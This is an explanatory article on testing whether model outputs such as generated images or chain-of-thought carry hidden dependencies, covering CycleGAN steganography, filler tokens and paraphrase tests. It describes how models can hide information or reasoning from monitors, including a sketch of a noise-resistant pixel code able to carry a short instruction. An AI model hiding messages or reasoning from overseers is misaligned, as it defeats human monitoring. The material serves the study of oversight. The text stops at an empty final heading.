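# Perturbing model outputs to test whether they carry hidden dependencies

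## What a hidden dependency is and how a perturbation tests for it

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one neural network to turn aerial photographs into maps and a second network to turn the maps back into photographs. The second network rebuilt details that no one could see in the maps, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that the map showed as solid grey.

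The map carried the details in a faint, fine-grained pattern of pixel values. The two networks developed this code without anyone designing it, because training rewarded them for recovering the original photograph and a plain map does not contain enough information to do that.

A model's output is anything it produces, such as an image, a text, a list of numbers or a written chain of reasoning. The reader is the model that takes in that output. It may be a separate model, a later stage of the same model, or a new model trained on the output. A hidden dependency exists when the reader's later behaviour relies on a part of the output that a person would call meaningless, such as pixel noise, the choice between two synonyms, a row of dots or the exact digits in a random-looking list.

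Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next. Developers and auditors read this text to find out what a model is doing, but *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) notes that such monitoring is only as reliable as the assumption that the text reflects the underlying computation. That assumption can fail because the model ignores the text and would have given the same answer anyway. It can also fail because of a hidden dependency, where the model does use the text, but not in the way a person reads it.

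### The general form of the test

Write z for the output, x for whatever else the reader receives (a question, say) and R for the reader. The tester picks a change T that should keep the meaning of z and scramble the rest, runs the reader on both versions, and compares. If s is a score such as one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, the result is the average drop

$$D = \mathbb{E}[s(R(x,z))] - \mathbb{E}[s(R(x,T(z)))]$$

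When there is no right answer to score against, a tester can instead measure the distance between the reader's two responses. Chu and colleagues, for example, added random noise to each map and averaged the absolute pixel difference between the photograph rebuilt from the noisy map and the one rebuilt from the clean map.

The choice between a score and a distance matters because gains and losses cancel in an average score. When Brauer and colleagues inserted meaningless symbols before the answer to some addition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open-weights language model, rose only from 21% to 24%. But about 9% of all the problems went from wrong to right, so about 6% must have gone from right to wrong. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have underestimated the symbols' effect.

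Replaying an output to a reader is not always possible. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions. The tester must be able to intercept the output, present it again, and score the reader's response without causing harm or irreversible effects in the world. Any effect of the hidden content must also appear before the test ends. Chain-of-thought generally meets these conditions, since a tester can paste the text back in. The timing condition is the least secure, because the test will miss a reader that picks up a hidden instruction but acts on it a month later.

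### Perturbation, ablation and resampling

Testers have used three families of change.

A perturbation changes the output without changing what it means to a human. For images, it can be faint noise, as with the maps. For text, it can be a paraphrase. Anwar and colleagues had a language model reword summaries of loan applications before another model used them to decide whether to approve the loans. For reasoning, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reworded the beginning of a chain-of-thought and then had the model rewrite the rest.

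Ablation removes a part or replaces it with something uninformative. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and recorded how an image classifier's label changed. The simplest version in text is to delete one word from a sentence and see whether a classifier's label changes. Lanham and colleagues applied ablation to reasoning by cutting the chain-of-thought short after each sentence and, in a separate test, replacing all of it with a run of periods.

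Resampling replaces part of an output with a fresh draw. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a chain-of-thought at a chosen sentence and had the model continue from there a hundred times to see how the spread of final decisions shifted. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) started with a model that had been given a fondness for some animal. They built new lists by drawing every number at random, at the frequencies that model had used, and checked whether a new model trained on the lists still acquired the fondness. An image generator that works from random draws could redraw one corner of a picture. The map-making network could not, at least as Chu and colleagues describe it, because it makes only one map from each photograph.

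Resampling produces a replacement that the model might have written itself, which Macar and colleagues call on-policy. A sentence that a researcher wrote by hand, or took from another model or another context, is off-policy. A reader may ignore an off-policy sentence, or be confused by it, for reasons that have little to do with the sentence it replaced.

### Why a meaningless part can matter

Most obviously, the part can carry a message. Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, and the dots on the roof are an accidental case of it. In text, the message might be in extra spaces, or in a habit of writing "large" to signal one thing and "big" to signal another.

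*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes three behaviours that the word "steganography" tends to lump together. In messaging, a model hides a value it already has in innocuous text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem step by step in a format that people cannot read, with no attempt to look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, it works out its answer inside text that looks like a reply to some unrelated task, which proved harder to learn than either of the other two. Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, so a positive finding under one of these names need not contradict a negative finding under the same name elsewhere. All these behaviours depend on the specific content of the text, so a change that alters the code should change what the reader does.

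Text that carries no message can still give the model that reads it room to compute. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token (a word or a fragment of one), so extra tokens between the question and the answer let it do more work, and the answer can draw on the internal results. When Brauer and colleagues put filler such as rows of dots there, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet helped by similar amounts. Replacing the dots with numbers therefore changes accuracy very little, although deleting them halves it. As a result, a rewording test can miss a large dependence on filler that an ablation detects.

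Extra computation may not fully explain the gain from filler tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) points out that inserted tokens also shift positions and redirect the model's attention. In one of its multiplication experiments, the gain persisted even when the filler tokens could not attend to anything before them, including the question, so the gain there did not come from computation on the question at the filler tokens.

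Finally, removing a part can make the whole input unfamiliar to the model. Jain and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a photograph of a flatworm. It labelled the original correctly, but with scattered patches blacked out it gave the label "crossword puzzle". It was wrong whether they removed the most important regions, the least important or random ones, and the grid of black squares resembles a crossword. So the error came from the squares and was little evidence about the regions they covered. A vision transformer, a type of network that can skip patches so that they need not be blacked out, kept its original label or gave a reasonable one such as "sea slug".

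Filler text can itself disrupt a model. Baherwani and colleagues found that using lists of animals or fruits as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to nearly zero. As accuracy fell, the model also abandoned its short answer format and produced long outputs. This looks much more like confusion about the task than a loss of arithmetic ability.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different input or produce a combination unlike anything in its training. To separate them, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. No constant carries information about the particular input,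 so if another uninformative replacement does more harm than the best constant, the excess must be spoofing. They studied components inside a model, but the same logic applies to its outputs.

On a task where the small language model GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, for the median component, substituting the best constant did only 11% as much harm as setting the component to zero, and 33% as much as substituting its average value. Most of the harm measured with those cruder ablations therefore came from spoofing.

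It is debatable whether unfamiliarity should count as a hidden dependency. The classifier does literally rely on not seeing black squares, but nobody blacks out squares in ordinary use, and the test doesn't help someone find out whether an output carries something hidden. It seems best to treat such a result as a fault of the test.

### Why either result is ambiguous

If the reader behaves the same on z and on T(z), it may have relied on nothing that T scrambles, or T may have left the hidden dependency intact. A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, for example, keeps the facts in the same order, and that order could be the code. In reasoning models, Macar and colleagues found that an idea they had removed at one sentence often resurfaced later in the reasoning. Resampling can fail in a way that is harder to notice. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that some sentences are overdetermined, meaning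 that fresh draws keep yielding much the same content, so the tester replaces the sentence without really changing it. Counting only the draws that differ in meaning from the original avoids this problem.

If the behaviour does change, the reader may have depended on something hidden. It may also have depended, legitimately, on a fact that T made vague or left out, or T's output may have been hard for it to read, like the crossword puzzle.

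Wording and meaning are hard to separate, even with great care. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that some traits pass from one model to another through faithful paraphrases, despite aggressive filtering for content with two judge models, keyword filters and manual inspection. The paper also reports that it could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning between the trait-bearing and neutral paraphrases.

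One widely discussed procedure retrains a model on paraphrased reasoning and compares it with a model retrained on the originals. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this is a poor way to evaluate encoded reasoning, because either outcome can be interpreted in a way that undermines the conclusion drawn from it. Lanham and colleagues regard none of their own tests as conclusive, and use each to argue against one particular way in which reasoning could mislead. That is reasonable, but it requires some idea of how often a test would detect the problem it is meant to rule out.

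The power of a test is the chance that it detects a hidden dependency when one exists. A false alarm is a result that suggests a hidden dependency when there is none.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a reader answers yes-or-no questions from summaries that another model wrote, and the summaries contain a hidden cue to the right answer. The reader scores 80% with the cue and 50% without it, which is the same as guessing. The true size of the dependency is therefore 30 percentage points.

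The tester does not know about the cue. She has a third model rewrite every summary, and the rewrite happens to leave the cue intact in 80% of them. The reader's accuracy becomes

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

which is a drop of 6 points, a fifth of the true dependency.

A different reader might also score 80% without using any cue, by answering from the facts in the summaries. The rewrite rounds off some amounts and loses a few dates, which lowers this reader's score by 6 points, also to 74%.

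In general, if the rewrite leaves the cue intact in a share r of cases, the cue is worth C points and the lost facts cost h points, then as a first approximation

$$D = (1 - r)\,C + h$$

The tester observes D but doesn't know any of the terms on the right-hand side. A drop of six points could come from a large dependency that the rewrite mostly missed, from some damage with no dependency, or from a mixture of the two. A drop of zero is consistent with a dependency of any size if r is 1.

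Chance adds its own uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. A score p on n independent items has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(p(1−p)/n), and the standard error of a difference between two separate sets of items is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. With 200 items per condition, that comes to

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.74 × 0.26/200) ≈ 4.2 points

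so the drop of 6 points is about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual convention a difference counts only above 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that chance alone crosses 5% of the time. The table gives the power at several sample sizes.

| Items per condition | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.2 points | 1.4 | about 30% |
| 770 | 2.1 points | 2.8 | about 80% |
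| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 4.5 | above 99% |

With 200 items, then, the test misses this dependency seven times in ten, even though the dependency accounts for all of a good reader's advantage over chance. A null result at that sample size is weak evidence against a cue, and someone who initially thought a cue was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to about 42%. The quality of the rewrite matters even more than the sample size. If the rewrite had left the cue intact in 95% of cases, the drop would have been 1.5 points, and 80% power would have required more than 11,000 items per condition.

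Miller recommends paired analysis, which can raise statistical power without adding thousands of new items. It tests the same items in both conditions and analyzes the difference on each item. If the reader answers identically wherever the cue survives and answers afresh where it is gone, pairing lowers the standard error at 200 items to about 2.2 points and raises the power to nearly 80%.

Real readers also vary from one run to the next on the same input. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per item can help a lot. In one of Miller's illustrations, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, which is still a little too large to reliably detect a drop of 6.

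Paraphrasing each of 200 summaries ten times does not produce 2,000 independent items, because paraphrases of the same text tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that ignoring this grouping can make a standard error look three times smaller than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by treating each question, with all its paraphrases, as a single unit.

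None of this helps with the reader that lost some facts. Its scores are the same 80% and 74%, so the same table applies, except that the last column is now the rate of false alarms. Going from 200 items to 2,000 raises that rate from about 30% to above 99%. The conventional 5% limit covers only false alarms due to chance, so it doesn't protect against a rewrite that damages the meaning.

Controls have to make this distinction, and some do it better than others. A null test compares two samples from the same unaltered condition, where the true difference is zero. It can expose a noisy scorer or an error bar that is too small, but not a bad rewrite, because nothing is rewritten. A more informative control is to rewrite summaries that never contained the cue. The reader that relied on the cue scores 50% on them before and after the rewrite, while the reader that relied on the facts again falls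 by 6 points. However, a tester who doesn't know what the cue is can't be sure which summaries are free of it. Some researchers therefore deliberately train a known cue into a model, called a planted dependency, and measure r, C and h directly.

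## Noise, compression and filtering in generated images, from 2017

Chu and colleagues generated the maps with a CycleGAN, a design that Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). A CycleGAN learns to translate images from one style into another without matched pairs. For example, nobody can photograph the same animal as a horse and as a zebra, but a CycleGAN needs only a collection of horse pictures and a separate collection of zebra pictures.

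Two generators train together. Write x for an aerial photograph, y for a map, F for the generator that draws the maps, and G for the one that turns them back into photographs and is the reader here. Alongside them train two discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. The discriminator for maps, D, outputs the probability that an image is a real map. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and F to lower it:

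$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_y[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(F(x)))]$$

This makes F's maps look like maps. It does not make them maps of the right place, since a generator that answered every photograph with a realistic map of somewhere else would do just as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip:

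$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\|G(F(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\|F(G(y)) - y\|_1$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The full objective adds the adversarial losses for both directions to ten times the cycle loss. Zhu and colleagues compare the idea to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence.

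The first term can reach zero only if no two photographs share a map. But as Chu and colleagues point out, a single map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in details the map doesn't show, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree.

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, at 8 bits per colour value, however, holds about 1.6 million bits whether it shows a photograph or a map. A street map made of flat colours uses only a small part of that, which leaves plenty of room for other information. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine-learning results, introduces the case as collusion. The word fits in a limited sense, because the loss rewards F and G jointly for a good reconstruction and does not require that a person be able to explain that reconstruction from the map.

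### What noise and compression did to the maps

Chu and colleagues trained their CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, for 500 passes through the data. Its reconstruction of a photograph it had not seen in training was nearly identical to the original, including the dots on the roof. Because the photograph was new, G could not have reproduced it from memory, and generating a typical roof would not have put the dots in the right places.

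To look for the signal directly, they applied adaptive histogram equalization, which exaggerates small differences between neighbouring pixels. This revealed a fine texture in areas of the generated map that had looked flat. They processed a real map from the training set in the same way, and the generated map showed an extra high-frequency signal, meaning variation from one pixel to the next. The comparison rules out the processing as the source of the texture, but it does not show that G uses the texture, since a generator could leave faint traces that no later network uses.

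The noise test addresses that. Written out, with n for the added noise, its distance measure is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,n}\|G(F(x) + n) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

V excludes errors that G makes even on a clean map. Chu and colleagues used Gaussian noise, varied its strength ε and spatial correlation σ, and averaged over 50 photographs. At low σ, the noise changes each pixel independently. As σ increases, neighbouring pixels change together and the noise looks more like soft blotches.

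V came close to its maximum once ε reached 3/256, or three steps on a brightness scale of 256, which is too little for anyone to see. If the network only passed the noise through to its output, V would grow in proportion to ε. The early plateau would be expected if faint noise wiped out a faint signal, leaving little for stronger noise to remove.

When Chu and colleagues varied the correlation instead, V dropped quickly and was near its minimum once σ reached 2. This shows that G is sensitive to fine-grained changes, not to any disturbance of that size. They also conclude that G is fairly robust to changes in low-frequency content, including the visible map. That may go too far, because faint blotches leave every road and park where it was, so the test doesn't really change the visible map.

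Compression had a similar effect. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG saves space by splitting an image into components from smooth to fine-grained and storing the fine-grained ones less precisely, because people barely notice them. Chu and colleagues give no figure or quality setting for this test, but it shows that everyday operations, not only artificial noise, can break the dependency.

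These results don't rule out the possibility that G is simply fragile. Many neural networks change their output under small pixel-level disturbances, even when no other network has encoded anything in their input. Adding the same noise to real maps, which F did not generate, would have been a useful control. If G's photographs had changed just as much, V would have been a measure of G's fragility and little evidence of a hidden message. Chu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

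### From fragility to a message

Better evidence comes from changing the photograph and following the change through the map. Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field at one spot, and in a second copy of the photograph at a different spot. They ran both copies through F and subtracted the original map, which gave two faint difference patterns, Δ₁ and Δ₂. They then added both patterns to the original map and gave the sum to G:

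$$G(F(x) + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

The resulting photograph contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts, although F had never received a photograph with two added trees. Scaling a pattern up or down also changed the reconstruction roughly in proportion. A particular faint pattern produced a particular, correct object, whereas a faint disturbance to a merely fragile network would have damaged the output. The pattern therefore carried information about the photograph that G could decode.

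Δ₁ spread far beyond the tree's location, yet G still drew the tree after the researchers masked out the distant pixels. F had therefore changed parts of the map that G did not need for the tree, which nobody could have learned by looking at the map alone. When added to an entirely different map, Δ₁ did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. Because the code depends on its surroundings, a tester cannot work out the pattern for "tree" on one map and search for it on others. The demonstration uses a single base photograph and includes no success rate, but it is hard to imagine that the result was accidental.

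Chu and colleagues connect the behaviour to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly to force a network into a chosen output. They picked a target photograph, started from an arbitrary map, and adjusted the map's pixels until G produced the target. For virtually any starting map, a change too faint to see was enough. Earlier attempts at the same attack on variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, had needed noticeable changes.

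An attack like this is weak evidence of a message on its own, because attackers can steer many networks that were never trained with a second network that encoded information for them. CycleGAN differs from those networks because its cycle loss has nearly the same form as the attacker's objective, with F in the attacker's place. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to the map were also enough to steer G. If F and G had been trained against each other, one would expect G to become harder to steer.

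Showing a hidden dependency therefore takes both kinds of evidence. The noise test shows that G relies on a part of the map that people cannot see, and the recovered dots and trees show that this part contains information about the photograph. As a remedy, Chu and colleagues proposed a fourth image channel where the generators could store the extra information openly, but they left it for later work.

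### Measuring the signal and training it away

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) extended the analysis to other models and to street scenes from the video game GTA V. Here the "map" is a segmentation map, which colours each pixel by class, such as road, car or tree. In one example, CycleGAN painted a car in the colours for building and tree, then reconstructed the original car perfectly, although nothing visible in the segmentation map indicated a car there.

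They suggest that the discriminator misses this because it never receives a real and a generated image of the same content. It therefore has to learn the variety of the whole collection, and a faint texture is hard to pick out.

Their noise measure, SN, resembles V. It takes the mean squared change in the reconstruction at each noise strength and adds these up over a range of strengths. Their other measure, quantized reconstruction honesty or RH, replaces the colour of every pixel with the nearest colour from the official palette and records how much the reconstruction error rises. With q for that rounding step,

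$$RH = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|G(q(F(x))) - x\| - \|G(F(x)) - x\|\big]$$

Rounding suits segmentation maps very well. To a person, the class colours carry all of such a map's meaning, so rounding keeps nearly all of that meaning and removes nearly everything else. Testers can rarely separate an output's meaning from the rest of it so cleanly.

The table gives both measures for CycleGAN, two versions of it trained with added defences, and two other translation models, UNIT and MUNIT. Lower values mean less dependence. UNIT passes both kinds of image through a shared internal code, and MUNIT separates content from style.

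| Model | RH, game scenes | SN, game scenes | RH, street maps | SN, street maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| CycleGAN trained with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 12.3 | 222 |
| CycleGAN with guess loss | 11.4 | 213 | 7.5 | 235 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 362 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 | 245 | 21.4 | 687 |

The two measures often give different results. On street maps, CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT lose about the same amount to rounding, but their noise sensitivity ranges from 251 to 687. On game scenes, UNIT loses little to rounding but is very sensitive to noise. A small RH can also mean that the clean reconstruction was already poor, and UNIT did translate game scenes badly. Even so, noise sensitivity does not reliably measure how much hidden information a map carries.

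Bashkirova and colleagues also ran the cycle in the other direction, from segmentation map to street scene and back, which comes close to the control missing from the 2017 work. A detailed scene can visibly show where the road and cars are, so no information needs to be hidden. For CycleGAN and MUNIT, the error grew in proportion to the noise, as expected without a hidden signal. In the scene-to-map direction, the error rose steeply and levelled off at about 10 brightness steps out of 256. UNIT was highly sensitive to noise in both directions. This could be a false alarm caused by general fragility, or UNIT could be hiding information unnecessarily.

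Another of their experiments makes the second possibility less strange. They trained CycleGAN to swap one computer-generated actor for another in the same pose and setting. Each image has one counterpart with as much detail, but they still report a hidden signal. The evidence for this case is thinner, consisting of a drop in noise sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 with noise in training, and a drop of about a third in translation error.

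One of their defences adds faint noise to the translated image before reconstruction, throughout training, so that a fragile code doesn't help the model reconstruct the original. The other, the guess loss, uses an extra discriminator that receives the original and the reconstruction in random order and has to pick out the reconstruction. Both defences also made the translations slightly more accurate, but with the guess loss the model still hid some details, such as road markings.

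A drop in noise sensitivity after training with noise is partly circular evidence that the hidden signal has disappeared, because the training rewards tolerance of noise either way. RH is a fairer check because it uses rounding, which played no part in the training. RH fell by two thirds on game scenes and by almost half on street maps, where noise sensitivity hardly changed.

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in microscopy. They used CycleGAN to turn masks into pictures of cell nuclei, which they needed to train a separate network to find nuclei in real pictures. A mask is a simple drawing that marks where each nucleus should be. In a severe case, the generated picture showed only one nucleus, but the generator that turns pictures back into masks still rebuilt the full mask almost perfectly.

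Their remedy was a filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. They removed the finest half of the patterns and converted the rest back into an image. They applied the filter only to images used in the cycle loss, so the discriminators still received unfiltered images.

The filter removed all fine structure, whether hidden signal or real detail such as foci, the small spots inside nuclei. Utz and colleagues argue that losing this detail doesn't matter for this task because making a mask requires only the outlines. That seems right, but the loss limits what the method could show on other tasks. If the reader had to count the spots, its performance would fall after filtering even with no hidden signal.

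They trained the nucleus-finding network on generated pictures paired with the rebuilt masks. If a mask shows nuclei that its picture lacks, the network learns to report nuclei that are not there, which should lower precision, the share of reported nuclei that are real. On the more varied of their two datasets, the filter raised precision from 74% to 94% and lowered recall, the share of real nuclei found, from 64% to 61%. On the more uniform one, where precision was already close to 100%, the filter made little difference at the same matching threshold.

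Utz and colleagues saw no remaining hidden signal by eye when they used the filter. A denoising network in place of the filter removed only part of the signal. Injecting Gaussian noise also removed the signal, but it made training unstable, and the combined score for precision and recall varied enormously over three runs. The filter was in place during training, so the generators could have learned to encode the signal in the coarser half of the patterns, but apparently they did not.

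That may not hold for other systems. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) examined networks built to hide one whole image inside another and reported that most of them favour middle as well as high frequencies. A filter that cuts only the finest detail could leave much of the hidden image in place, and lowering the cut-off removes more visible detail.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deleting part of an image produces an image unlike anything the model was trained on, the same problem that led to the "crossword puzzle" label. One solution is to retrain the model on altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to check methods that estimate which parts of an image matter to a classifier. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

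Hooker and colleagues rank the pixels of every image by estimated importance. They then overwrite the highest-ranked pixels, in shares from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour, in both the training and test images. They train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat each training run five times because two runs never yield quite the same model. If accuracy falls further than it does after overwriting randomly chosen pixels, the ranking has identified pixels that matter.

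The random condition shows how misleading deletion can be without retraining. ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on clean images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With 90% of the pixels overwritten at random, the same trained model scored 0.5%, while a model trained on such images scored 63.5%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points lost. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough for most of the task, but a tester who saw only the 0.5% might have concluded that the deleted pixels held nearly all the useful information.

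Hooker and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data in which only 4 of each example's 16 numbers carried information about the label. They deleted the useless numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the deletions reached the informative numbers. On the real images, three widely used importance methods had appeared to work without retraining but were no better than random choice with it.

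However, ROAR retrains the classifier before the final test, so it does not test the original model. If the same information sits in two places, the original may rely on one while the retrained model learns to use the other, and accuracy stays high. ROAR therefore measures whether the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks, not whether a particular model was using them. The latter is usually more pressing for an auditor with a deployed system. Experiments that retrain language models on rewritten reasoning have the same problem.

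One could test the maps by freezing F, compressing its output, and retraining only G. If the roof dots came back, that would show that the compressed maps still encoded them and that the original G could not decode them in that form. The noise training and the cosine filter do not settle this, because both let F change as well. They show how the generators behave under new training conditions, which is useful for prevention but is weaker evidence of what the original maps contained.

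### Images as reasoning steps

Some newer models generate images while solving a problem, such as a maze with part of the route drawn in, and then continue from them. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a large set of visual puzzles and then altered its intermediate steps. The model scored 0.638 with everything intact, 0.533 without the intermediate text, and 0.530 with text that contradicted the right step, such as "left" for "right". It scored 0.190 with strong noise added to the intermediate image and 0.099 with the image removed.

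The model clearly depends on its images, but strong noise can destroy the visible drawing along with anything faint, so the result can't show whether the images carry a hidden signal. Part of the drop may also come from the model's unfamiliarity with noisy images. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a version of the model with meaningless placeholders instead of the intermediate text, and it scored 0.629, almost as much as the original. A version trained with a single image in place of the sequence scored 0.527. These changes don't exactly match the ones made after training, but the pattern resembles ROAR, where a part that seems important when removed from a trained model can matter much less to a model trained without it.

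*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. The model asks for an edit to the picture, such as a highlight or an auxiliary line, and a separate program draws it and returns the picture. In the test condition, the returned picture looked natural but was wrong. Over 1,200 problems, this lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, depending on the model, but changed 33% to 54% of the answers. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. On questions about 3D scenes, accuracy fell by more than 10 points on average.

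GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% when it reasoned in text alone, 44.6% with correctly returned pictures and 42.3% with wrong ones. A model can evidently depend on an image that does not help it. But a person could see the difference in the wrong pictures, and a separate program drew them, so this too tests open rather than hidden dependence.

Other systems do their visual reasoning in latent tokens, which are internal lists of numbers that never become a picture. Tests on these systems have mostly found that the answers do not depend on what the tokens contain. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced the tokens with random noise of the same mean and spread, so that the replacement would not be unfamiliar to the model, and the answers barely changed. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tried several uninformative replacements on four such systems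 and for each one found at least one replacement that left accuracy about the same. The models therefore did not need the content of the tokens, and any harm from the other replacements was probably spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) likewise found that models with visual steps in their reasoning largely ignored the visual information.

None of these experiments added faint, graded noise to generated images, as the 2017 study did. It is still unknown whether current models encode information for their own use in image details that people can't see.

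### What noise would miss

Images suit this kind of test because a tester can make a change as small as she likes, measure it in brightness steps, and increase it gradually while watching the reader's output. She can also choose whether to disturb fine or coarse structure. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because even the smallest edit swaps one symbol for another.

Pixel noise can still fail to destroy a message spread over many pixels. Suppose a generator hides one bit in each block of 32 by 32 pixels by either making the whole block one brightness step lighter or leaving it alone. Independent noise of three steps per pixel, the strength that ruined the CycleGAN reconstructions, largely averages out over the block's 1,024 pixels. It moves the block's mean by only about 3/√1024, or 0.09 steps, so the bit survives. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 such blocks in each of three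 colour channels, so it can carry 192 bits, or 24 characters of plain text, which is enough for a short instruction but far too little to rebuild a photograph.

Blotchy noise with a correlation length close to the block size would disturb this code, and rounding to a palette would erase it if the map's colours are fixed in advance. A code in the layout is harder to disrupt. If the generator signals by drawing a road two pixels further left, or by choosing which of two parks to show, neither faint noise at any scale nor rounding the colours affects the signal. The tester would have to shift, bend or redraw parts of the map, and redrawing a road may make the map inaccurate.

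## The first tests on written reasoning, 2023

Researchers can't add faint noise to text, so the first tests on written reasoning made coarser changes. Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic altered a model's chain-of-thought in four ways and recorded the effect on its answers. Three months later, Roger and Greenblatt hid random messages in model-written text and measured how much of them survived a rewrite (*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, 2023). Their measurements on known codes help to interpret the earlier study's results when a rewrite leaves the answer unchanged.

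### Four changes to a chain-of-thought

Lanham and colleagues worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. Newer models have long since overtaken it. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, on school science
- AQuA, algebra word problems
- LogiQA, logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam
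- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects
- HellaSwag, on choosing the right continuation of a text
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions

For each question, they had the model reason step by step 100 times. They then asked for the single most likely answer and read off the probability the model gave to each option. The chains of reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

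One intervention cut the reasoning short to test whether it was post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the answer was already settled. For a chain of four sentences, the model had to answer after seeing none of them, then after the first one, two and three. If its answer after one sentence is the same as its final answer, the other three sentences made no difference to it.

Inserting a mistake tests the same hypothesis. In one example, 30% of a population owned a television, 24% of those owned at least four, and the model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. A separate model then rewrote one sentence of the reasoning, changing 24% to 20%. The original model continued from there and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. A model that ignored its reasoning would still have answered 7.2%.

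For the paraphrase test, a language model reworded the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, with instructions to convey exactly the same information. It did not see the question, so that it would not steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning and answered. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and a paraphrase of the whole chain would have revealed it.

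The filler test replaced the entire reasoning with a run of periods, ranging in length from zero to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for that question.

| Change | Hypothesis it tests | Result that would support the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer was settled before the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake | The answer was settled before the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
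| Paraphrase the beginning | The wording carries information that people can't read | Accuracy falls |
| Replace everything with filler | Extra tokens help by giving the model room to compute | Accuracy rises above the level without reasoning |

An unchanged answer is therefore a bad sign after an inserted mistake and a good sign after a paraphrase.

Only the paraphrase and filler tests check directly for hidden dependencies. Cutting a sentence removes both its meaning and any code in its wording, so a changed answer shows that the model used the sentence but not whether it used the meaning or the code. Truncation is still a useful preliminary check, because if a model gives the same answer with no reasoning at all, the answer probably doesn't depend on a code hidden in the reasoning.

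### How much the answers depended on the reasoning

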